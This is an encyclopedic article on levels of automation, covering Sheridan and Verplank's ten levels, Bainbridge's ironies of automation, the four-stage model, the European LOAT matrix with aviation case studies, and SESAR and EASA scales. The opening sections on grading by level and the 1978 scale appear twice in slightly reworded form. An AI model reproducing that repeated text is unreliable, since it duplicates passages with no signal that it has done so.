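# Levels of automation: taxonomies for decision steps and for road vehicles, and the safety of the middle levels

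## How automation came to be graded by level and by stage

A level of automation is a grade for how much of a function a machine performs, from fully manual to fully automatic. Engineers, regulators and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, apply such grades to aircraft, process plants, hospital equipment and cars. The engineering society SAE International publishes the best-known scale today, which has Levels 0 to 5 for road vehicles. European air traffic researchers have another, the Level of Automation Taxonomy (LOAT). Both scales followed research on cockpits, process plants and undersea vehicles. That research led to a worry, which now extends to partly automated cars, that a person who only watches a machine work may notice its failure late and take over badly.

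*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human formerly did. The chapter also lists levels of automation from high to low, since saying only whether a system is automated would leave out most of what a designer or user needs to know.

A simple bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rate and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a reading leaves the normal range. The doctor works out what is wrong, chooses a treatment and gives it. A more elaborate monitor combines the readings into a likely diagnosis. Another also recommends a drug and a dose, and one connected to an infusion pump can deliver the drug as well. All of these monitors are automated, but the doctor has a different job with each. The consequences of a mistake by the machine also differ,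 from an unnecessary walk to the bedside after a false alarm to a wrong infusion that can harm the patient before anyone looks.

Even in the version with the pump, the pump might wait for the doctor's approval, start after a minute unless the doctor objects, or start at once and leave a record. So a designer has to decide which steps of the task the machine performs and how much control the person keeps at each step. Researchers call the first the stage of automation and the second its level, and they worked out the levels first.

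### The ten levels of 1978

An early way to divide work between people and machines was to ask which did each thing better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of such comparisons, which Sheridan's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* reproduces. Fitts judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgment. He judged machines better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, and reasoning deductively. Faster computers and better sensors have since made several of his entries out of date. Even an updated list would still assign each ability to either people or machines, with no place for tasks they share.

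Scales for dividing work between people and machines appeared from the end of the 1950s onward, and *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* (2015) compares a long series of them. The one most later authors cite came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. Human divers were reaching their limits of depth and skill, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do varied underwater jobs alone. The practical choice was supervisory control, in which a person hands tasks to a machine and then monitors it. In one system being built at the laboratory, an operator could teach an arm to remove a nut from a bolt by gripping the nut, turning it half a circle, pulling, and turning again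 if the arm met resistance. The operator then started the routine with a button and could interrupt it by pulling the control stick.

Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten arrangements between steering a robotic arm by hand and letting it work entirely on its own.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
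| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and acts on it |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses among the few and acts |
| 4 | Proposes a single option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal once it has approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a set delay | Can veto during the delay |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
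| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask in order to find out |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | Learns only what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Has no part |

The scale measures different things at different levels. From Level 2 to Level 4, the computer generates the options and leaves fewer and fewer of them for the person to weigh. Levels 5 and 6 concern consent. At Level 5 the computer waits for the person's approval, while at Level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time. From Level 7 upward, the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in what the person is told afterward. A single number therefore covers who generates the options, who chooses, who can stop the action and who is told.

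This short table is a later condensation. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reports that the original ran to three pages and listed human functions beside computer functions, with arrows to show which depended on which. The person could request options, select an action, approve it or ask for a report; the computer could get options, select an action, start it and report to the person. The short version shows mainly the computer's side. The wording of the levels has also changed. In a revised list on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, the human at Level 1 does the whole task except for the machine's actual operation. That wording suits an undersea arm, which has motors at every level. The scale grades control over the decision, so even a powerful machine can be at Level 1.

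The original title also limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", so level 10 meant that a computer handled one decision without a person. Later writers extended the scale to whole systems and teams. Johnson and colleagues showed the problem with this using the robot cars in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. A car that completed the set course without a driver was fully autonomous at that task but still could not go to the store and bring back groceries. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is defined narrowly enough, so a level means little unless the task is specified.

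Johnson and colleagues also doubted the order of the levels. If a computer narrows the options to a few and the person has no other way to learn what it left out, the computer may have more influence over the outcome than one would expect at such a low level. This objection seems right to me, though it applies more to careless readings of the scale than to the scale itself.

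## How automation came to be graded by level and by stage

A level of automation is a grade for how much of a function a machine performs, from fully manual to fully automatic. Engineers, regulators and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, apply such grades to aircraft, process plants, hospital equipment and cars. The engineering society SAE International publishes the best-known scale today, which grades road vehicles from Level 0 to Level 5. European air traffic researchers have another, the Level of Automation Taxonomy (LOAT). Both scales followed research on cockpits, process plants and undersea vehicles. That research led to a concern, now also raised about partly automated cars, that a person who only watches a machine work may notice its failure late and take over badly.

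*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human used to do, and lists levels of automation from high to low. Saying only whether a system is automated would leave out most of what a designer or user needs to know.

A bedside monitor can automate more or less of a patient's care. The simplest version tracks heart rate and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a reading leaves the normal range. The doctor then diagnoses the problem, chooses a treatment and gives it. A more elaborate monitor combines the readings into a likely diagnosis. Another also recommends a drug and a dose, and one connected to an infusion pump can deliver the drug as well. The doctor has a different job with each monitor, and a mistake by the machine has different consequences.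 A wrong infusion can harm the patient before anyone looks, whereas a false alarm means an unnecessary walk to the bedside.

Even the version with the pump could work in several ways. The pump might wait for the doctor's approval, start after a minute unless the doctor objects, or start at once and leave a record. So a designer has to decide which steps of the task the machine performs and how much control the person keeps at each step. Researchers call the first the stage of automation and the second its level, and they worked out the levels first.

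### The ten levels of 1978

An early way of dividing work between people and machines was to ask which did each thing better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list based on that principle, and Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, reproduces it. Fitts put people ahead at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgment. He put machines ahead at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, and reasoning deductively. Computers and sensors have since overtaken people on several of his entries. The list also assigned each ability to either people or machines, so it had no place for tasks they share, and updating the entries could not fix that.

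Scales of how people and machines share work appeared from the end of the 1950s onward, and *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* (2015) compares them. Later authors usually cite the scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) produced at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. Human divers were reaching their limits of depth and skill, and nobody could yet build a robot to do varied underwater jobs alone. The practical choice was supervisory control, in which a person hands tasks to a machine and monitors it. In one system under construction at the laboratory, an operator could teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm would grip the nut, turn it half a circle, pull, and turn again if it met resistance. The operator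 started the routine with a button and could interrupt it by pulling the control stick.

Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten ways of controlling a mechanical arm, from steering it by hand to letting it run entirely on its own.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and acts on it |
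| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses among the few and acts |
| 4 | Proposes a single option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a set delay | Can veto during the delay |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Has to ask in order to find out |
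| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | Learns only what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Has no part |

The scale measures different things at different levels. From Level 2 to Level 4, the computer generates the options and gives the person fewer of them to consider at each level. At Level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, while at Level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time. From Level 7 to Level 9, the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in what the person learns about it afterwards. A single number therefore combines who generates the options, who chooses, who can veto and who finds out.

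This short table is a later condensation. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reports that the original ran to three pages and listed human functions beside computer functions, with arrows to show how one led to another. A person might request options, approve an action or ask for a report, and the computer might get the options, select one, start the action and tell the person about it. The short version shows mainly the computer's side. The wording of the levels has also changed. In a revised list on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, the human at Level 1 does the whole task except for the machine's actual operation. That wording suits an undersea arm, which has motors at every level. The scale grades control over the decision, so even a powerful machine can be at Level 1.

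The original title also limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". Level 10 thus meant that a computer handled one decision without a person, but later writers applied the scale to whole systems and teams. Johnson and colleagues illustrated the problem with the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US competition for driverless cars. A car that found its way over the set course was fully autonomous at that task but might still be far from able to go to the store for groceries. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is defined narrowly enough, so a level means little unless the task is specified.

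They also doubted the order of the levels. If a computer narrows the options to a few, and the person has no other way to learn what it left out, the computer may have more influence over the outcome than one would expect at such a low level.

Sheridan wrote in his textbook that he and Verplank wanted the scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that they never meant it to guide design. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him making the same point in 2018 and adding that the US government's categories for automated vehicles were an example of levels that did not suit their context.

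### Why a person makes a poor backup

The 1978 scale records who does what, but not how well people will do the part left to them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that this part is often one that nobody could do well. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators control continuous industrial processes from a control room, and took some examples from the flight deck.

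Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer's errors can themselves become a major source of trouble, and the operator is left with the tasks the designer did not know how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like a novice. Because a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong with the process, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual but has neither.

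Knowledge of the plant also fades without use, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would have no chance to acquire. Operators also need short-lived knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who must act within moments of an alarm has no time to do so and decides on very little information.

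Bainbridge thought monitoring was the harder task, though it looks easier. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Keeping a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her deeper objection, which led her to call the task impossible, was that the computer is used because it decides faster than the operator and takes more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was inadequate for the task in the first place, it is unclear why it should now overrule the computer's.

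The work could also be unpleasant. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present through the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. The National Research Council noted in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) that such work was spreading in the United States, where automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do."

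Bainbridge's remedies depended on how quickly a failure unfolds and how easily the process can be stopped. The system should shut itself down if that is simple and inexpensive, and operators can respond by hand if they have several minutes to work out what is happening. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. An aircraft in flight is a harder case because a person or an automatic system has to keep it stable. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. To preserve operators' skills, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems,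 which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Her argument applies most strongly to about Levels 6 to 9 of the 1978 scale, where the machine acts and a person watches or stands by. At lower levels the person still makes the choice and keeps some practice at it, and at Level 10 no one is waiting to take over. This reasoning underlies the suspicion of intermediate levels, although Levels 6 to 9 lie well above the middle of the ten-point scale, and "intermediate" refers to different arrangements on different scales.

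Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own. The half-hour limit applies to watching something on which almost nothing happens, whereas a driver watches a changing road, so her paper cannot show how badly people supervise a car. It does explain why people could fail at it without being lazy or having poor character. *The ironies of human factors (2025)* extends her argument to the profession's habit of treating human variability as a liability, even though training, procedures and automation would seldom work without that variability.

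Three terms recur in the study of automation. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Complacency is the habit of checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty a person has in noticing a fault and taking over after a machine has been doing the task. Lost awareness, complacency, faded skill or a combination of them can cause it.

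Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* recounts the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which shows how these can occur together. The ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and the navigation system began to estimate the position from speed and heading alone. For more than 24 hours the crew followed an electronic chart that showed the ship on its intended course while it drifted many miles away. They missed warnings from boats in the area, lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water, and discovered the failure when the ship ran aground. Complacency partly explains this, but so does the chart, which showed the ship's position clearly without indicating that the data behind it had become worse. A better display might have alerted the same crew, so Lee and Seppelt blamed the fit between people and equipment more than either one.

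Lee and Seppelt also described other ways automation changes a job. When paper mills moved their operators from the plant floor to control rooms, the operators could no longer use vibrations, sounds and smells to judge how the process was running. A flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route, reduces work in the quiet phases of a flight but adds programming during the busy preparation for landing, a pattern Lee and Seppelt call clumsy automation. People also adjust their behaviour to the machine. Their trust in it often changes slowly and may not match what it can do. They may also offset a safety gain by taking less care, which Lee and Seppelt offered as one reason why antilock brakes had not made cars as much safer as expected.

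### Four stages, each with its own level

By the end of the twentieth century, researchers had a scale for how far a single decision was automated and a list of ways automation could weaken the people working with it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) combined the two. Sheridan had offered the 1978 levels only as a description, but the new model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far.

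It divides a task into four stages and grades each from fully manual to fully automatic. The bedside monitor can illustrate them:

- **Information acquisition** is the gathering of data. A monitor that displays every reading does little here for the doctor's attention, and one that filters out the readings it classes as unimportant does a great deal.
- **Information analysis** is the work of drawing inferences from the data. A line that projects the trend in blood pressure is a modest form of it. A single diagnosis from many readings is a strong one.
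- **Decision and action selection** is the choice of what to do, such as a drug and a dose. The ten levels of 1978 fit this stage best.
- **Action implementation** is the execution of the choice, by the doctor's hand or by the pump.

The level of automation can vary largely independently from stage to stage. A system may diagnose a patient fully automatically and leave the doctor to choose the treatment unaided, or it may choose the treatment automatically once the doctor has made the diagnosis. A system therefore has four grades, one for each stage, rather than a single number.

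To compare whole systems, researchers later combined level and stage into a degree of automation, a rank order in which a higher level or a later stage counts as more automation. This order cannot rank some pairs of systems, because levels and stages have no common unit. For example, it cannot rank a monitor that analyses data at a high level but leaves the choice to the doctor against one that does little analysis but helps a little with the choice.

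A designer using the model first asks which of the four stages to automate, then what level to consider at each. Parasuraman and colleagues first judged the candidate levels by their effects on the human operator's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. If the evidence indicates that people and machine together do better than manual operation at Level 4 but worse above Level 6, the designer has a provisional range from 4 to 6. Secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action, then narrow the range. The designer repeats the evaluation if the answers conflict, and carries out the same process for each stage.

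Putting human performance first was deliberate. A designer who began with reliability might automate everything the machine does well and leave the operator with the leftover tasks that Bainbridge described. But the procedure has no formula for weighing one effect against another, such as a lighter workload against poorer awareness, and its results can be no better than the evidence about how people perform at each level.

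Parasuraman and colleagues worked through air traffic control as an example. Controllers, who keep aircraft safely apart, had far less automation than pilots. According to an article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, cockpits had acquired autopilots and flight management systems many years earlier, while tools at about Levels 2 to 5 were only beginning to appear at controllers' workstations. The article also treats the old dispute over whether operators should stay "in the loop" as a question of which level to use.

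Parasuraman and colleagues recommended high levels of automation for the first two stages, provided that the equipment proved reliable. A computer could collect aircraft positions, project their paths and warn of a coming conflict. They accepted high levels for choosing how to resolve the conflict only where the risk was low. In risky situations, as when one aircraft has to climb through the altitude of another in crowded airspace, they advised designers to stop at Level 4, where the computer may suggest a solution but the controller has to decide. If designers went higher, they recommended automating the last stage only moderately, so that the controller still had to do something to carry out the instruction and kept some awareness of the traffic.

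## The Level of Automation Taxonomy in European aviation

The four-stage model of 2000 included a detailed list of levels only for decisions. About a decade later, a European team needed lists for all four stages to compare real equipment in cockpits and air traffic control centres, so it wrote the Level of Automation Taxonomy (LOAT). The team worked within SESAR, a European research programme for modernising air traffic management.

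According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *16.05.01 Final Project Report*, the project team had to find automation problems that could block parts of the programme's plans and write guidance for designers on dealing with them. The team listed likely problems from earlier research, SESAR documents and expert interviews. It then collected examples of automation and looked for lessons that other projects could reuse. To compare the examples, it needed a common way to describe how much each system did.

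In *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (HindSight 20, Winter 2014), Luca Save, a human factors specialist who led the project, explained why the team did not simply reuse the ten levels of 1978. HindSight is a magazine from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe. One reason was that few tasks in modern transport are fully manual or fully automatic, so the two ends of the scale were almost empty in practice. Trams in street traffic normally still have drivers. Even the driverless metro in Toulouse relies on platform doors and an isolated track to separate its trains from their surroundings, and such systems still need people to monitor them remotely.

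The other reason was that the 1978 scale fits only decisions well. When a computer merges the signals of several radars into one picture, it proposes nothing for a controller to approve or veto, so most of the ten levels do not apply. The team therefore wrote a separate scale for each stage. Save and Beatrice Feuerberg, who took part on behalf of Airbus, published the taxonomy in 2012.

### Four columns of different lengths

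The LOAT is a matrix with a column for each stage, from information acquisition (A) to action implementation (D). The code B3, for example, means level 3 in column B. The table below condenses the definitions in *Guidance Material for HP Automation Support* (Save, Tomasello and colleagues, 2013), where "HP" stands for human performance.

| Level | A: Information acquisition | B: Information analysis | C: Decision and action selection | D: Action implementation |
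|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person uses no tool | Person works in their head | Person generates the options and chooses | Person acts by hand |
| 1 | Person uses paper or another non-digital aid | Person uses paper or another non-digital aid | Person uses paper or another non-digital aid | Person uses a mechanical tool without software |
| 2 | System helps collect data; person filters it | System compares data when the person asks | System proposes options; person may choose a different one | System guides or does part of an action; person starts each action and keeps full control |
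| 3 | System filters data by the person's settings | As B2, with alerts when a result needs attention | Person must choose a proposed option or ask for new ones | Person starts a sequence and can modify or stop it |
| 4 | Designers set the filter; person can see its criteria | System analyses data and gives alerts, using parameters the person set beforehand | System decides and informs the person | Person starts a sequence and can stop it |
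| 5 | Designers set the filter; person cannot see its criteria | As B4, but designers set the parameters | System decides and informs the person only on request | System starts a sequence; person can modify or stop it |
| 6 | | | System decides without informing the person | System starts a sequence; person can stop it |
| 7 | | | | System starts a sequence; person sees only part of it and has few chances to stop it |
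| 8 | | | | System starts a sequence; person can neither watch nor stop it before it ends |

Columns C and D are longer because the team needed more levels to describe decisions and actions precisely, so the same number can mean very different degrees of automation in different columns. For example, A5 and B5 are full automation of their stages, while D5 is the lowest level at which a system starts an action by itself.

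Automation in the ordinary sense begins at Level 2. Level 1 covers simple aids, such as the paper flight strips that controllers use to compare the details of different aircraft and plan ahead. Including these aids makes comparisons over time fairer, because otherwise a controller who moved from paper strips to a screen would seem to have had no help before.

In column A, the levels differ mainly in who decides what the person sees. Suppose a controller's screen can hide aircraft outside a band of altitudes. If the controller sets the band, the screen is at A3. If the designers set it, the screen is at A4 if the controller can look it up and at A5 if not. The software may filter aircraft the same way at A4 and A5, but a controller at A5 cannot tell what kind of aircraft might be missing.

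Column B begins with analysis on request. At B2 a controller might ask whether a planned climb would bring one aircraft too close to another, and the system would compare their paths. B3 adds an alert if the result needs attention. The definition of B4 no longer requires a request, so the system can keep checking and interrupt the controller when it finds something. The controller still sets the parameters in advance, such as how close two aircraft may come before the alarm sounds, while at B5 the designers set them.

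The largest step in column C is from C3 to C4. At C2 the person can ignore the system's proposals and come up with another option. At C3 the person can only choose from the system's options or request more, but still makes the decision. From C4 upward the system decides, and the levels differ only in whether the person learns of the decision, much as Levels 7 to 9 did on the 1978 scale.

C5 and C6 require the action to be at D5 or higher. At lower levels in column D, a person has to perform or start the action, which they cannot do without knowing what the system has decided. C4 has no such requirement, because the system can announce its decision and leave a person to carry it out.

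Column D combines who starts an action with who can change or stop it. A person starts the action at levels up to D4, and the system starts it from D5 onward. At D3 a person can modify a sequence while it runs, and at D4 can only stop it, but at D5 can modify it again. The order therefore rests on a judgment that starting an action matters more than being able to adjust it. Someone who cares mostly about recovering from a fault might rank D5 below D4.

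Save and colleagues acknowledged that the boundaries between the columns are blurred. An instruction to climb is a decision, but it also guides the pilot who carries it out, so it can appear as both C4 and D2. They also considered the taxonomy suitable for any field with automation, which would include cars.

### Twenty-six functions in the air and on the ground

The team applied the matrix to 26 automated functions, nine in aircraft and 17 on the ground. It rated functions instead of whole products because parts of the same product can support different stages. Brake to Vacate, for example, helps an airliner slow down in time to leave the runway at a chosen exit, and Save and colleagues counted it as four functions. They rated the part that helps pilots select the exit at B2 because it analyses information on request. They rated the automatic brakes at C6 and D6, the warning of a possible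 runway overrun at B5, and the protection that acts against an overrun at C4 and D6.

A function qualified if it changed how people and machines worked together, affected air traffic management and was reasonably new. The last condition ruled out equipment that had been in use for more than ten years without much change. For each function, the team recorded the task before and after automation, the levels in each column, and the human problems that the automation might ease or leave unchanged. The team gathered this information from documents and interviews with people who knew the equipment.

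Save and colleagues split two of the ground systems into smaller parts when they summarised the ratings, for a total of 29 entries. Five of the nine airborne entries had a rating for action implementation, compared with two of the 20 on the ground. Nine of the ten ground functions rated for decisions (column C) were at C2, where controllers could follow the advice or do something else, while the three airborne functions rated in that column were at C4 or C6.

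Save thought it only partly true that cockpits are more automated than control rooms. Flying involves much physical action, whereas controllers mostly monitor, plan and talk. Machines that replace an action look like "real" automation, so cockpits seem more automated even where controllers have better tools for gathering and analysing information. Controllers' radar displays, for instance, are much more capable than a pilot's collision-avoidance display, which shows nearby traffic but is too limited for pilots to use it to keep their own distance from other aircraft.

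The ratings also fit the advice that Parasuraman and colleagues gave to designers of controllers' equipment, which was to automate information handling heavily and decision-making more cautiously. Ten of the 21 ratings in column B were at B5, the highest level in that column, and no rating in column D was above D6.

The exercise was a weak test of the taxonomy, though. The team used the same examples to develop the matrix, so their fit with it is not independent evidence. The team also chose functions partly by which documents it could obtain and had only one partner from the airborne side, which Save and colleagues said biased the sample. None of the 29 entries was at C3, C5, D3, D5, D7 or D8, so the exercise could not show whether people can reliably tell those levels from adjacent ones.

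### A collision-avoidance manoeuvre, by hand and by autopilot

An Airbus change to the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) is the clearest example of what the separate columns can show. TCAS exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and warns the crew if one comes too close. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to change or maintain vertical speed so that the two aircraft pass at different altitudes.

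Originally, the pilot had to disconnect the autopilot and the flight director, the display that shows the pilot where to steer, and then raise or lower the nose until the vertical speed matched the one that TCAS required. This way of flying was unfamiliar, and reports from aircraft in service showed that surprise and stress could lead crews to respond badly. They might stray too far from their altitude, injure people in the cabin or fail to communicate properly with air traffic control.

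Airbus connected TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on when the advisory arrives, it flies the manoeuvre, and the crew can disconnect it at any moment and fly by hand. Aircraft with this mode have been in operation since November 2009.

Save rated both arrangements at C4, because TCAS chooses the manoeuvre and informs the crew in both. They differ in column D. A pilot who flies the manoeuvre by following the display is at D2, since the system guides an action that the pilot starts and controls. With the autopilot, the system starts and performs the sequence while the crew watches and can stop it, which is D6. A single scale for the whole system would have to show this change as a higher level, and a reader might wrongly conclude that TCAS had gained a larger role in deciding where the aircraft goes.

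The project's two accounts rate the hand-flown manoeuvre differently. In the earlier guidance, Save and colleagues put it at D1, the level for mechanical tools without software. D2 fits the definitions better, because a computer works out the vertical speed and displays it to the pilot. Since the scale's own developers gave the same manoeuvre two ratings, other users will probably disagree on some ratings too.

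Save objected to claims that the pilot was out of the loop or that the change had eliminated pilot error. The crew still has to monitor the manoeuvre, be ready to talk to the controller and take the necessary steps once the danger has passed. Save and colleagues expected less stress and fewer late, excessive or opposite reactions. They also listed problems that the design did not remove, including loss of skill and excessive trust in the automation.

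This example complicates the suspicion of having a machine act while a person watches, since Airbus moved crews into that role to make flying safer. The arrangement might work here because the manoeuvre is short and an alarm has just alerted the crew, so nobody has to stay attentive for hours while nothing happens. Bainbridge's concern about fading skill still applies to a crew that rarely flies the manoeuvre by hand. Save and colleagues described the safety gain as an aim and gave no accident or incident rates to show that Airbus had achieved it.

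### Where controllers were better off with a lower level

On the ground, the project found cases in which more automation did not help. One involved medium-term conflict detection, software that predicts whether aircraft will come too close to each other. Some versions check for a conflict only when a controller asks, typically before giving an aircraft a new instruction. Others run automatically and raise an alert when they predict one. Both kinds analyse information, so they belong in column B, but the automatic versions have a higher level of automation.

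Save reported that which version worked better depended on the airspace. The automatic alerts gave controllers more support where the traffic was fairly simple. In airspace where many aircraft were climbing or descending, the software predicted their paths less accurately, so its automatic alerts would often be false. Controllers there did better with the version that responded only when asked, which still helped them find conflicts and interrupted them with fewer false alarms.

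The higher level was worse because its predictions were worse, and a tool that offers information unprompted exposes the controller to more of its mistakes. This can explain the result without assuming that people lost awareness or skill. More accurate predictions might reverse the result in the same airspace. Parasuraman and colleagues had already treated poor reliability as a reason to lower a level, and this case shows that the same software can need different levels in different places.

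The other case involved an arrival manager, which works out a sequence for aircraft approaching an airport and advises controllers on how to achieve it. The team compared two versions. The less directive one showed how much time an aircraft needed to gain or lose. A "G" beside the aircraft meant it should gain two minutes or more, and "LL" meant it should lose six minutes or more. The more directive version gave an exact ground speed, such as 286, and an exact time to begin the descent.

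The controllers preferred the less directive "LL" advice to the exact instructions. The exact instructions would have produced a steadier sequence of aircraft if controllers had followed them strictly, but the terrain and the layout of the airspace often made the ideal continuous descent impossible. A controller who could not use the exact speed and time had to ignore the advice altogether. With the "LL" advice, a controller could still achieve the delay the software specified by slowing an aircraft at its current altitude or bringing it down early in steps.

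Save described it as the lower of the two levels, although the difference is not obvious from the matrix. Controllers could reject the advice in both versions, which is the definition of C2. The directive version also resembles C4, where the system chooses one action and reports it. In practice, the versions differed in how much of the plan the advice specified, which the LOAT does not grade separately.

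Save gave no figures for either case. The evidence on conflict detection came from several validation reports, while the evidence on the arrival manager was a preference in one operational setting. The two cases illustrate how a higher level can fail, but they cannot establish how often it does.

### One ladder again: the European ATM Master Plan

Four separate scales may be useful to the designers of individual tools, but the organisations that plan and regulate European aviation have since returned to single scales. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), which sets out how Europe intends to modernise air traffic management (ATM), uses one scale, from Level 0 to Level 4, for all of air traffic control. The automation is meant to handle growth in European flights, from nearly 11 million in 2019 to a forecast of about 16 million in 2050.

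The ladder uses the same four stages as the LOAT, which it calls perception, analysis, decision and execution, but each of its levels is defined by a combination of them. It also gives the controller a role at each level above 0 and, if the automation uses artificial intelligence, shows the corresponding level on the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) scale.

| Level | What the automation does | What the controller does | Controller's role | EASA AI level |
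|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Low automation | Gathers, exchanges and analyses data | Takes every decision and implements it | | 1A |
| 1: Decision support | Offers several options or a range of solutions | Chooses and implements the action | Enhanced decision-maker | 1B |
| 2: Resolution support | Proposes the best solution, then implements what the controller has decided | Accepts the solution or substitutes another | Director | 2A |
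| 3: Conditional automation | Selects the best solution and implements it | Supervises and can override it | Supervisor | 2B |
| 4: Confined automation | Takes and implements all decisions within a predefined scope | Supervises when the automation asks, outside that scope | Safeguarder | 3A |

The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects Europe to operate at Level 0 in 2030, with machine learning gradually introduced into some supporting tasks. By 2035 it wants to reach Level 2, using speech recognition, better predictions of flight paths, and tools that direct controllers' attention to what matters. The goal for 2045 is Level 4 in certain phases of flight, with lower levels when a situation falls outside the system's scope. Most routine messages would then pass between machines instead of by voice. According to its *Automation roadmap*, simple tasks can reach high levels without artificial intelligence,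 but complex ones will probably need it.

At Level 3, the controller decides which aircraft the automation will guide and can overrule it based on information it lacks. At Level 4, the system handles everything within its scope without reporting each decision, and alerts the controller to supervise when it is about to leave that scope. If the controller intervenes, operations return to Level 3.

This plan faces the problem Bainbridge described in 1983, since by 2045 people would perform only the tasks too complex for the automation. The SESAR Joint Undertaking recognises the need to preserve controllers' skills and to involve controllers in designing the new systems, and it plans to watch for early signs of declining performance. It does not say how controllers would stay in practice at tasks the automation normally performs.

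The names of these levels can also mislead anyone who knows the scale for cars. The Master Plan and SAE International both call their Level 3 conditional automation, but the Master Plan requires the controller to supervise at that level, whereas SAE International does not require the person in the car to supervise while the system drives.

### EASA's levels for artificial intelligence

EASA had a different purpose, which was to decide what evidence to demand from a company that wants to put machine learning into an aircraft or a control centre. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA started with the four stages of the 2000 model and a version of the LOAT that it credited to HARVIS, a later research project. That version separates automation that supports a person from automation that performs a function alone. EASA then added the person's authority, meaning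 the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

At Level 1 the system assists a person, either in gathering and analysing information (Level 1A) or in making a decision (Level 1B). At Level 2 the person and the system work as a team. A Level 2A system can carry out actions automatically, but the person can check every decision and keeps full authority. At Level 2B some authority passes to the system, and the two can reallocate tasks as they work. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that talks with a human pilot and adjusts the plan with them.

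Level 3 gives the system the authority to make and carry out decisions. At 3A, a person can still override the system when an alert shows that safety requires it. For example, one operator overseeing a fleet of drones can end the flight of one that is in trouble. At 3B, no person is involved in the operation. EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. This level covers automatically gathering and analysing information without interacting directly with a user and with no link to a decision. The Master Plan's Level 0 is different and corresponds to EASA's Level 1A.

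Under Issue 02, EASA assigns AI levels only to systems that contain machine learning, so an ordinary autopilot has none, however much of the flying it does. The level and how serious a failure would be both help determine which safety objectives a developer has to meet. EASA said that for the time being it would not accept machine learning in the most safety-critical components.

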